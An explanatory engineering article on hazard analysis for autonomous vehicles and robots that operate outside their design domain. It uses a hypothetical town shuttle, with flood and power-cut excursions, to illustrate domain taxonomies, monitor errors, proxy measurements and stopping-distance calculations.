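# Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems Operating Outside Their Design Domain: Using STPA, HAZOP and FRAM

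## What it means to operate outside the design domain

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that works out, before a system enters service, how it could hurt someone. For an autonomous system, which makes decisions without direct human control, the analysis starts with a description of the conditions in which the system will run. Developers gather safety evidence for those conditions, such as a certain amount of rain, type of road and range of speeds. Sometimes the system keeps running after the conditions have changed, or when it turns out they never held.

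This problem is small for a few autonomous systems that work in tightly controlled surroundings. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. Cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with people work in much less controlled surroundings, and McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that such systems always stay within their intended domain.

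### The domain, and what counts as leaving it

The *design domain* is the set of stated conditions within which engineers have assured the system's autonomous operation. Assuring it means establishing justified confidence in it, usually through a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the automotive industry, the design domain is called the operational design domain (ODD). A team at the University of York calls it the operational domain model (ODM) because it wanted a term that fits more than road vehicles.

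The two terms also differ in substance. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines the ODD as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function" (ISO, 2022). The York team's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* defines the ODM as the scope within which developers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). A company can design a vehicle for heavy rain and still have no evidence that it copes with heavy rain. Such weather is inside the ODD but stays outside the ODM until the company can demonstrate that the vehicle is acceptably safe in it. York's stricter definition suits hazard analysis better because the analyst needs to know which conditions the evidence covers.

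A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers round a fixed loop through a town centre. Its design domain allows speeds up to 25 km/h, dry weather or moderate rain, and a road surface free of snow and standing water. A remote operator can talk to the passengers and take over if necessary. If snow starts to settle and the shuttle keeps driving itself, it begins an *excursion*, a period of autonomous operation outside the design domain. It is not an excursion if a member of staff drives the shuttle manually through the same snow.

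An excursion outside the design domain is not necessarily dangerous, but nobody has shown which excursions are harmless. Hawkins and colleagues expect time outside the domain to be limited, or even transient, and they note that the environment outside is often not particularly different from the one inside.

### Losses, hazards and hazardous scenarios

A *loss* is an outcome that the analysis aims to prevent. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) counts injury, property damage, pollution and a failed mission as losses. He defines a *hazard* as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environment conditions. For example, "the shuttle is moving too fast to stop within the clear road ahead" is a hazard, even though it may cause no harm until a child runs out from behind a parked van.

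The phrase "worst-case" can mislead an analyst working from the domain description. The analyst will tend to choose the worst weather that the domain permits, which for the shuttle is moderate rain, and leave snow out of the analysis. ISO 21448 defines "hazard" slightly differently, as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, so a hazard list written to that standard may not correspond line by line to one written to Thomas's definition.

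A *hazardous scenario* adds a moment and a choice. Hawkins and colleagues write it in a fixed form:

`<operating scenario> <relevant environment state(s)> AND <decision>`

In one filled-in example, a self-driving car is approaching a roundabout (operating scenario), a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right (environment state), and the car enters the roundabout (decision). A decision to change nothing also counts, as in another example where an insulin pump maintains its infusion rate while the patient's blood sugar rises. The examples deliberately leave out what the system took to be true. The car's software may have missed the cyclist, or detected the cyclist and misjudged the gap. Those are candidate causes to investigate once the scenario is on the list.

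The same form works for excursions, provided that someone thinks to put a condition from outside the design domain in the middle slot. For example, the shuttle is following its route, there is flood water across the road, and the shuttle keeps its planned speed.

### Three cases that look alike

Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian at walking pace. A bystander could not tell which of several quite different stories lay behind it.

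A fault can occur inside the design domain, as when a brake controller fails on a dry afternoon while every stated condition holds. Car makers handle such cases under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. According to ISO, the standard addresses faults that make the vehicle deviate from its intended function, which is assumed to be safe.

The system may have met an unforeseen scenario inside its design domain. For example, on a dry afternoon, with no faults in the system, two workers were carrying a large mirror across the street and the perception software classified the reflection as open road. Pedestrians and dry weather are both within the domain, but nobody had considered the mirror. Hawkins and colleagues draw such scenarios as a red area within the boundary of the domain. Because developers have not identified these scenarios, nobody has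 assessed or mitigated them. An urban street has too many possible scenarios to list, so the realistic aim is to keep the red area small through simulation, review by people with varied experience, and comparison with data from systems in the field.

ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although no part has failed, whether or not the developers foresaw the scenario. Under the standard, this happens when a *triggering condition* in the scenario activates a *functional insufficiency*, which is a gap in the vehicle's specification or a limit on its performance. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

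The shuttle may instead have made an excursion, still driving itself after snow had settled. This, too, could have happened without anything breaking. Everything involved may also have been foreseen, since the developers knew about snow and excluded it from the operational design domain (ODD) for that reason. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* therefore lists operation outside the ODD as a separate source of dangerous deviations, alongside errors in specification and design and failed interactions between the vehicle and its environment or driver.

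Faults and excursions from the ODD can overlap. ISO counts the vehicle's condition, including its sensing and computing capabilities, as part of the ODD, so by that definition a failed sensor is both a fault and an excursion. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) likewise puts "a failure or out-of-ODD condition" into a single sequence of events, with the same response from the user. That makes sense for someone in the driving seat, who has to act either way. An analyst still needs to distinguish them, because faults are found by examining the design, while excursions are mostly found by examining the operating environment. Whether the ODD includes the vehicle's condition is a matter of convention, but a team has to decide before sorting its findings.

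### Why analysis inside the domain gives no answer

If an analysis assumes that the system stays within its design domain, the resulting safety case claims only that the risk is acceptable under every condition in that domain. The risk outside the domain could be high or low. Further testing inside the domain adds support for the claim but doesn't extend it to conditions outside.

Braking shows how this works in practice. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a requirement that a car keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Engineers calculate the distance from assumed properties, and the friction of the road surface is one of them. For the shuttle, a simplified version covers only the distance travelled after the brakes take hold:

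*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 25 km/h (6.9 m/s) and *μ* = 0.5, a plausible value for wet tarmac, the shuttle stops in 4.9 metres. At *μ* = 0.2, which is nearer to packed snow, it needs 12.3 metres. Suppose that the engineers had set a clear distance of 6 metres on the strength of the first figure. On snow the shuttle can keep its 6 metres faithfully, with every component in working order and every test report still true, and run into whatever is in front of it.

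### Six ways in which an excursion arises

In Stage 7 of the SACE guidance, which covers "out-of-context operation", Hawkins and colleagues list six situations in which a system may be operating outside its domain. The flood and sleet examples below are theirs, and the shuttle illustrates the other situations.

1. **The surroundings change suddenly and without warning.** An autonomous road vehicle meets a flash flood. The driving function cannot handle flood water safely, and the vehicle had no chance to anticipate or avoid it.
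2. **The system fails to recognise the boundary.** Thin snow covers the road, and the shuttle's software classes the surface as wet tarmac.
3. **The boundary is poorly defined or ambiguous, or it has moved.** An agricultural robot may work in rain but not in snow. During heavy rain the temperature is low, the rain becomes sleet and the sleet becomes snow, and the robot has no clear point at which it left its domain.
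4. **The system recognises the boundary too late.** The shuttle needs a minute of wheel-slip readings before it classes the road as icy, and it drives on ice for that minute.
5. **The system recognises the boundary but cannot hand over.** No operator or other function is available, or the handover itself fails, and continuing autonomously is the safest option left. The shuttle is halfway over a tram crossing, say, and the remote operator's connection has dropped.
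6. **The system leaves autonomous mode too slowly.** This can take seconds or even minutes.

Better sensing would help with only part of this list, namely boundaries that the system misses or detects late. It would not prevent a flash flood or free up an operator, and it could not settle where sleet ends and snow begins if the people who wrote the domain left that open. Hawkins and colleagues use the change in the weather to illustrate both a boundary that the system fails to recognise and one that is ambiguous. The two problems can easily occur in one event, when the robot misses a boundary that nobody has clearly defined.

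A failed handover differs from the other cases on the list because the system has detected that it is outside its design domain but continues operating. Fallback behaviour is what the system should do in the meantime to keep risk low.

The six situations most naturally describe a system that starts inside its design domain and ends up outside, but a system can also start outside. Elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues attribute this case to an error in detection or processing that should never happen. In the ISO standard, a person can cause it. A driver who activates the automation outside the ODD commits "direct misuse", even if the vehicle has a location check to prevent it. For the shuttle, that person might be a dispatcher who sends it out at six in the morning onto overnight snow, a possibility that an analyst working only from the six situations could miss.

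### The three methods

Hawkins and colleagues then require an analysis of which excursions can lead to harm. They name HAZOP, STPA and FRAM as techniques that could do this, but they do not show how to apply any of them to conditions outside a domain.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, began in chemical plants, where analysts examined the flows of material through the system. A team takes one flow, quantity or function at a time and combines it with guide words such as "more", "none" or "late". The team then lists the resulting deviations from what the designers intended and judges which are dangerous.

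*STPA*, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, was developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT and is based on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the working instructions. The analyst studies the control structure, which consists of the people and automated controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes how the analyst finds commands that cause a hazard when a controller gives them, withholds them, gives them at the wrong time or stops them too soon. The analyst then identifies the scenarios that could lead to a loss.

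The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel first published the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004 as a model of accidents. Analysts use it to study functions, which can be anything a machine, a person or an organisation does, and the links between them. They then describe how ordinary variations in several functions could combine into an unexpectedly large effect, even if none of the functions has failed.

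Hawkins describes HAZOP and STPA as the two techniques most commonly used for autonomous driving. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) counts HAZOP among the tools whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. Because she created STPA, it would be better to test her judgment on a worked case.

### The standards and their current editions

SAE J3016 defines the terms for road vehicles and sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to the roles of the human user and the system. In ISO's summary, Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD and Level 5 an unlimited one, so a Level 5 vehicle by definition cannot leave its ODD. At Level 3, a person must be ready to respond when the vehicle leaves its ODD, while at Level 4, which includes the town shuttle, the system must respond by itself. SAE International's *Taxonomy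 and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the April 2021 edition, and ISO/SAE PAS 22736 is its technical equivalent. BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the status "Current, Under Review", and DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists the planned successor as ISO/SAE CD TS 22736.

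ISO 21448 provides the model of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies, along with the treatment of misuse. The first edition, published in June 2022, is still current. ISO has approved work on a second edition, which the Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists as a working draft as of 3 July 2026 in its catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

UL 4600 covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The third edition dates from March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), and ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) lists it as the most recent.

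SACE is guidance rather than a standard, and it applies to autonomous systems of any kind. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mainly changes Stage 8, on verification, and makes a few minor changes elsewhere, so the advice on excursions from the design domain is essentially unchanged since the first issue of July 2022. Stage 7 requires developers to show that the system will detect when it is leaving its domain, stay safe while crossing the boundary, and have a strategy for the time outside. The first input to that work is a description of the environment beyond the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues do not expect this description to be exhaustive, and an analyst can examine only the outside conditions that someone has thought of.

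## Describing the outside and listing the ways a system can get there

In Activity 22, the first in Stage 7 of the SACE guidance, the team describes the environment outside the design domain and analyses the scenarios that could arise there. Hawkins and colleagues suggest describing this environment in a table that compares each relevant feature inside the domain with its counterpart outside and notes the difference. The team also outlines how the difference may affect what the system does.

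One of the paper's examples is a drone that loses contact with its base station after severe weather blows it out to sea. Two rows of a table would cover this case, one for the change in the surface below from land to water and one for the loss of the radio link. Landing may be the drone's best response to trouble over a field but the wrong one at sea.

The table can include only what someone has imagined, so it matters who fills it in. Hawkins and colleagues want people who understand the operating environment and can establish the most likely hazards. In a town, that could mean a bus driver who knows where water collects, a drainage engineer and someone from the electricity company. But asking for likely hazards steers the discussion towards things these people have already seen, and a driver with twenty years on the route may never have driven it during a blackout.

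### The shuttle and its two excursions

The hypothetical shuttle needs a fuller specification before anyone can fill in a table for it. The invented figures below replace the rougher ones used so far. The developer has raised the top speed to 30 km/h and has gathered evidence for shallow standing water, because a ban on all puddles would have stopped the service after every shower. The design domain now allows:

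- rain up to 10 mm/h
- standing water up to 5 cm deep
- junctions with working traffic signals.

The shuttle has a rain sensor on its windscreen but cannot measure the depth of water. One remote assistant serves ten shuttles, and can talk to passengers, approve a manoeuvre or take over one vehicle at a time.

These limits resemble those of the Capri project's off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial's domain, included in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), allowed rain up to 10 mm/h and "small depths only" of standing water, and ruled out flooding.

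In *excursion A*, heavy rain has stopped, but an underpass on the shuttle's route is still flooded. In *excursion B*, a power cut after dark puts out the signals at every junction in the town centre.

| Excursion | Feature | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | What changes for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rainfall | Up to 10 mm/h | None (still within the limit) | Nothing; the sensor reads zero, as on a fine day |
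| A | Water on the road | Up to 5 cm | 30 cm at the lowest point | Water may reach the motor and brakes |
| A | Kerbs and lane markings | Visible | Under water | Cameras lose the edge of the road |
| A | Other traffic | Drives through | Stops, reverses or turns round | Vehicles may come towards it in its own lane |
| B | Junction signals | Working | Dark | It has no signal to obey |
| B | Street lighting | On after dark | Off | Cameras pick up pedestrians later |
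| B | Mobile network | Available | May fail as backup batteries run down | It may lose the remote assistant |
| B | Remote assistant | Handles occasional requests | Faces up to ten requests at once | It may have to wait |
| B | Drivers and pedestrians | Follow the signals | Negotiate by eye contact and by edging forward | It has to predict less regular behaviour |

The first row is useful even though nothing in it lies outside the domain, because it shows that the shuttle cannot infer the flood from the weather. The row about the remote assistant matters because staffing is based on requests arriving one at a time. If all ten shuttles stop at dark junctions and each request takes three minutes, the last shuttle waits 27 minutes for an answer.

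### From a taxonomy to a list of excursions

To find excursions less obvious than floods and power cuts, a team can work through a *domain taxonomy*, a standard list of the attributes that a domain definition should cover. Several exist for road vehicles. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), published for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, presents one with six top-level categories and 22 subcategories. Khastgir wrote another, the 2020 edition of PAS 1883, for BSI, the British standards body. It informed the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the current PAS 1883 as a guide to using that standard. A new project should therefore start from ISO 34503, though Khastgir's older text remains useful for its detail.

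ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), groups attributes under three headings. Scenery includes junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

ISO also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real-world conditions in which people will expect the vehicle to operate. The standard is confusing about which is larger. In a single clause, ISO says that the target domain often contains the ODD, then to generally expect the reverse, and then that it depends on the design. For hazard analysis, the useful conditions to identify are those that will occur in the town but fall outside the ODD. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain.

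The analyst takes one attribute and writes down the domain's limit and what lies beyond it. Someone who knows the route then says where and when that could happen, and the result goes into the inside/outside table. If the developer has already completed a domain checklist, each "no" identifies an excursion. Capri's checklist has a "no" against icy surfaces, flooding, potholes, ruts and loose surfaces. Entries marked "not applicable" are also worth checking. Capri's vehicles ran in a space shared with pedestrians, so lane markings and traffic signs did not apply, but a vehicle that strayed onto a public road would meet both.

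Excursion A comes from this exercise, because Khastgir lists flooded roadways and standing water as separate surface conditions. Standing water collects in a dip, whereas a road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can carry it away. He gives no depth at which one becomes the other, so the shuttle's 5 cm limit has to serve as the boundary.

Excursion B is harder to find. Khastgir classifies roundabouts by whether they have signals, but not by whether the signals work, and his taxonomy has no attribute for the public electricity supply. An analyst could list dark junctions, unlit streets and a lost mobile connection separately without noticing that one power cut causes all three. Khastgir also deliberately leaves the human dispatcher out of the ODD, so no attribute would have prompted the row about an overloaded assistant. Control room staff would be more likely to suggest it.

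Teams can add attributes that a taxonomy lacks. In *Safe Integration of Autonomous Machines in Underground Mining Environments*, Castellanos-Ardila, Hansson and Punnekkat extended Khastgir's taxonomy with attributes for mines, including electrical supply, ventilation and tunnel lights. They filled in a checklist for a single-lane tunnel 5 km long and 6 m wide. The checklist allows monitored machines, but the box for monitored persons is empty, so a driver who climbs out of a broken-down truck puts every autonomous machine in the tunnel outside its design domain.

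### Counting the combinations

Several conditions usually leave the design domain at once. Khastgir advises developers to consider weather attributes in combination, such as a high rate of rainfall with a strong breeze, which makes the list of conditions much longer.

Suppose that the team settles on twelve attributes for the shuttle: rainfall, snow and ice, wind, fog, light, water on the road, road works, junction signals, the mobile connection, satellite positioning, the kinds of road user present, and the shuttle's own speed. If each attribute is either inside or outside its limits, the number of ways to have exactly *k* of them outside is:

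12! / (*k*! (12 − *k*)!)

This gives 12 single excursions, 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2) and 220 triples (12 × 11 × 10 / 6), or 298 in all. A patient team could discuss them all in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each.

The real number is larger, because an attribute can leave the domain in more than one way. A signal, for example, can be dark, flash amber or stick on green. If every attribute can leave in three ways, there are 36 singles, 594 pairs and 5,940 triples. At the same ten minutes each, they would take about 1,100 hours.

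Even that count misses some excursions. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. At 55 mph in rain it is outside its domain, although the domain permits 55 mph and rain separately. He warns that a checklist may not capture such dependencies and recommends written statements for them. Written statements can also omit limits. Capri's checklist allows only small depths of snow and standing water, but the written version of the same domain allows both without a depth limit. An analyst using only the written version would not identify deeper snow or water as outside the domain.

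### Cutting the list down

In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) generated and screened triggering conditions for a small case, an emergency braking function on a mobile robot. They defined its domain as a one-way road with dry asphalt, clear weather and a stationary obstacle. From ISO 21448 and a BSI taxonomy, they built a database of conditions arranged from broad categories down to specific entries such as heavy snow. They then added one condition at a time to the domain so that the origin of any hazard would be clear.

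Heavy snow could shorten the range of the robot's laser sensors so much that it detected the obstacle too late. Fog could register as an object and make the robot brake unnecessarily, and heavy rain could lengthen its stopping distance. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues call these triggering conditions, but since the stated domain is dry and clear, all three are also excursions from it. The work shows that the method can be carried out on a simple function, but not how well it handles pairs of conditions, which the team left for later iterations.

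They first screened conditions for *plausibility*, keeping only those that made sense for the defined domain. A team looking for excursions has to change this rule, because it needs to find conditions that the domain excludes. The team should instead keep conditions that make sense for the place. For example, it can leave out snow for a heated warehouse, but not for a town whose shuttle is simply not permitted to drive in it.

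Plausibility screening can also remove combinations that only look contradictory. In the shuttle example, water can keep running into the underpass after the rain stops, and a blocked drain can hold it there for days. A quick reviewer might still delete "no rain, deep water" as impossible, which would remove excursion A from the analysis. Before the team deletes a combination, someone should explain what physically prevents it.

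Screening by *shared cause* keeps the combinations that one event could produce. Safety engineers already look for common causes of component failures, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that this happens throughout development. The team applies the same approach to the surroundings by listing events such as a storm, a power cut or a street festival and asking what else each would change, rather than starting with the 220 triples. The power cut in excursion B leads directly to the triple of dark signals, poor light and a failing mobile connection.

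Looking for shared causes can also reveal a bad probability estimate. Suppose the underpass floods on four days a year and the power fails on two. If the two were independent, they would fall on the same day about once in 46 years, and most teams would drop the pair. But suppose an electric pump drains the underpass and one of the two power cuts usually comes during a storm. The pump then stops when the town needs it, and excursions A and B may occur together every year. The weakness of this screen is that it drops true coincidences and any shared cause the team doesn't know about, and a software engineer is unlikely to know about the pump.

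Severity is a natural way to decide which conditions to examine first. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues rated the harm from each condition on a scale from S0 to S3, and how often it arises from E1 to E4. Heavy snow and heavy rain each received S2 and E1, and heavy fog received S1 and E2. For excursions, analysts assign such ratings before they have analysed what the system would do, so the ratings are closer to informed guesses than to results.

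Low severity is a poor reason to delete a single condition before the team has formed pairs and triples. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins describe an autonomous robot that low light alone need not disable, because streetlights can illuminate the area ahead and the robot has an infrared camera. A light level of 11 lux or less becomes dangerous if both the lighting and the camera fail, which leaves the robot effectively blind. A team that had already deleted low light as harmless would miss that combination.

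*Field data* can correct the team's sense of what happens. Developers use data from systems in service to check scenarios inside the domain. For scenarios outside it, a team can also use the council's flood reports, the electricity company's record of power cuts and the log of road closures. Vehicle data alone would mislead, because a careful dispatcher keeps the shuttles in the depot in bad weather. If a shuttle's log shows no floods for a year, the shuttle may just have been parked during any floods. New routes have little data, and there are few records of rare events anywhere.

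The best way to start on combinations is to look for conditions that share a cause, which can produce a short list as well as trim a long one. People who know the town can then judge which combinations are plausible, and the team can work through them in order of severity. The team should add an excursion if it appears in field data, but should not remove one just because it does not appear there. It should also keep a record of anything it sets aside and why, because a new route or a second winter may change that decision.

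### How finely to divide the features

All these counts depend on what the team treats as one attribute. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem in dividing the domain itself into elements. The analysis misses differences that affect safety if the elements are too coarse, and the combinations become unmanageable if they are too fine.

Hawkins and colleagues' first example is an office robot whose domain lists "walls" and "doors". Some sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a wall or door made of translucent material, so the domain must also specify the material. Their second example is a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area. The category "people" is too broad for this domain because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so Hawkins and colleagues make them separate elements.

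A broad entry in the domain description also widens the domain. Under Khastgir's rules, a developer who names only a broad attribute must comply with everything beneath it. If the shuttle's domain allows "vulnerable road users", it allows every kind of vulnerable road user. A child on a scooter is then inside the domain, even if every test used adults, and an analyst who looks only outside the domain will miss this gap in testing.

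Each division adds combinations to consider. Splitting "people" in two, for example, turns twelve attributes into thirteen and adds 12 pairs and 66 triples to the simple count. Osborne and Hawkins therefore advise against cataloguing every object by size, colour and texture at the start. They begin with a rough description and add detail when a safety analysis shows it is needed. They first described their own office delivery robot's surroundings as rooms, corridors, walls and doors. The analysis then identified objects that might be hard for the chosen sensors to detect, and they tested a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three under every lighting condition. The approach is reasonable but unproven, since Osborne and Hawkins have tried it on only this one application.

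They also recommend looking for the variable that causes the harm. Rain may matter because it obscures a camera or because it leaves water on the ground, and these effects require different measurements. In the flooded underpass, even a very precise rainfall limit would be irrelevant because the harm depends on the depth of the water.

A practical test for the shuttle is whether a division would change what it can sense or what it ought to do. Separating dark signals from those stuck on green easily passes this test, because the shuttle's cameras can in principle detect a dark signal, but a signal stuck on green looks exactly like a working one.

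## Analysing the crossing of the boundary

To stay out of a flooded underpass, the shuttle has to detect that the water is outside its design domain and then change what it is doing. Hawkins and colleagues treat these steps separately in Stage 7. Activity 23 covers recognising the boundary, and Activity 24 covers the changes between autonomous and non-autonomous operation involved in crossing it.

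A system can detect that it is crossing the boundary and still fail to respond safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, slowed down and kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) links the event to severe weather in San Antonio. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. Because the car had detected the water, an analyst who studied only its sensors would have missed the defect.

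### The recognition grid

The *domain monitor* is the part of the system that judges whether it is still inside its design domain. Hawkins and colleagues examine the monitor's judgment in at least four cases: the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters. In each case they look for three kinds of error:

- **Timing:** the monitor recognises the boundary too early or too late.
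- **Accuracy:** it reports a boundary that is not there (a false positive) or misses a real one (a false negative).
- **Holding:** it keeps a verdict for too long or drops it too soon.

That makes a grid of twelve cells, and because every error can go in two directions, the team has 24 questions to answer. The grid below gives one answer per cell for the shuttle, with A marking the flooded underpass excursion and B the power cut.

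| Case | Timing | Accuracy | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | A: It detects the water at 25 m but needs 34 m to stop | A: It classes deep water as wet road and keeps its speed | A: Reflections come and go, so it drops the detection and speeds up again |
| Crossing | B: It registers the dark signal only once it is in the junction | B: It classes a signal hidden by a lorry as dark and brakes hard | B: It acts on the last colour it detected, green, after the lamps go out |
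| Approaching from outside | A: It registers the far edge of the water early and accelerates with its wheels still under water | B: It passes one junction running on a generator and concludes that the power is back | B: It drops its "outside" verdict between two dark junctions, where there is no signal to detect |
| Re-entering | B: The signals come back on, and it moves off against a red light that it has not yet registered | A: It classes a dry patch between two flooded dips as the end of the flood | A: It treats the road as flooded long after the water has gone, and blocks the lane |

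Teams are most likely to neglect the bottom half of the grid, because a system returning to its domain seems to be getting safer. Some of the shuttle's worst entries are there. A monitor that checks only the signal in front of it has nothing to check between junctions. If "no dark signal detected" counts as "inside the domain", the shuttle will speed up towards the next dark junction.

False positives also belong in a hazard analysis. The shuttle's domain allows puddles up to 5 cm deep, so a shuttle that brakes sharply for a shallower one has made an error that may injure a cyclist close behind.

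Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the system sufficiently mitigates every hazardous cell. Developers can test scenarios for each cell, but tests only sample the boundary. Where the boundary has a complicated shape, developers may also need simulation and analysis.

### Proxy measurements, margins and hysteresis

Often the system cannot sense a domain limit directly and has to use a *proxy measurement*, something it can sense that stands in for the limit. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's domain has a maximum rain intensity, and the car already has a rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The developers treat the wipers' switch to rapid mode as the boundary. They accept this proxy because the switch happens at a lower rain intensity than the domain's limit.

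Wiper speed works as a proxy for the rain limit because, provided that the sensor works, the wipers switch to rapid before the rain exceeds the limit. The shuttle loses some service as a result. If its wipers switched at 8 mm/h, it would stop for rain between 8 and 10 mm/h, which it can handle safely.

Although most standing water comes from rain, the rain sensor cannot detect water that remains after the rain stops. In Excursion A, the shuttle waits at a stop while the storm's rainfall exceeds 10 mm/h. When the rain ends, the reading falls to zero and the shuttle sets off again towards an underpass with 30 cm of water in it. Lowering the threshold would not help, because a reading of zero passes any threshold.

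The developer needs a measurement that tracks the depth of water in the underpass. Total rainfall over the past several hours would be a closer proxy, but it would miss flooding from a blocked drain or a burst main. A gauge on the underpass wall would measure the depth directly, as long as the mobile network could deliver the reading. The cheapest safeguard is probably a rule that closes the underpass on the shuttle's map after heavy rain until someone has checked it.

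Waymo's interim remedy resembles that rule. NHTSA describes weather-related controls and map changes that keep the cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding is more likely. Weather controls still depend on someone applying them in time. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by then several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

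Even a direct measurement needs a margin, because sensors lag, drift with age and give noisy readings. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but applies a simpler rule of flying only in winds below 12 km/h. The 3 km/h difference leaves room for error in the wind reading, but the rule omits gusts. In a steady wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 22 km/h, the rule would permit flight even though the gusts exceed the drone's limit. At a steady 12 km/h, the rule is safe only if gusts stay below about 1.7 times the steady wind (20 / 12), and the team should document that assumption.

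A margin must also specify the direction in which the system would cross the boundary, and some boundaries can be crossed in more than one direction. Hawkins and colleagues mention a tumour detection system trained on patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A patient of 50 is too old for the first group and too young for the second, so a single age threshold cannot describe both limits.

*Hysteresis* reduces repeated switching when readings hover around the limit. The system counts as outside its domain once a reading passes one value, and as inside again only at a stricter value. Suppose the drone measures winds of 11, 12.5, 11.5, 12.2, 11.8 and 8.5 km/h in turn. With a single limit of 12 km/h, it switches between inside and outside four times. If it may return only below 9 km/h, it switches twice. Hawkins and colleagues suggest biasing hysteresis towards early recognition, or holding the "outside"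 verdict for a minimum time.

Rapid switching matters most when each switch hands control to someone else. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ship that may repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back as the width of the seaway varies. The crew may not be ready to take over, or the ship may keep control in a channel too narrow for it. Choosing a route through wider channels avoids many of these boundary crossings.

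### How late is too late

The timing column needs numbers. The distance that the shuttle needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold, and *a* the deceleration. The shuttle travels at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s). Assume a delay of 2 seconds, and braking at a gentle 2 m/s² because passengers may be standing. It covers 16.7 m during the delay and 17.4 m while braking, about 34 m in all.

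Now suppose that its cameras can recognise the water only from 25 m away. After the delay, 8.3 m remain, and the shuttle reaches the water at

√(8.33² − 2 × 2 × 8.33) = 6.0 m/s

or about 22 km/h. More than a quarter of its speed has gone, but it still drives into the flood. The monitor's verdict was correct, and a test that scored only correct and incorrect verdicts would have passed it.

By the same formula, the shuttle could stop in time if the delay fell to 0.9 seconds, or if it braked at 4.2 m/s², which might throw a standing passenger to the floor. It could also stop in time if it approached the underpass at 24 km/h, because its stopping distance would then be just over 24 m. Lowering the speed limit on that one stretch of the map looks like the easiest of these changes.

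Reducing the detection delay makes the monitor less accurate. A monitor that waits for several camera frames to give the same result raises fewer false alarms, but at 30 km/h the shuttle travels another 4.2 m during each extra half second. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between detection delay and the average time between false alarms, in which stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay. A team therefore cannot fill in the timing and accuracy columns independently.

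Developers should run this check on the domain itself. To show how limits interact, Hawkins and colleagues imagine a vehicle that may drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 m and its speed is below 60 mph. A car travelling at close to 60 mph would need about 45 m to stop, even if it braked at 8 m/s² with no delay. If it relied on what it could detect within those 10 m, it would recognise almost any obstacle too late to stop, despite obeying every limit.

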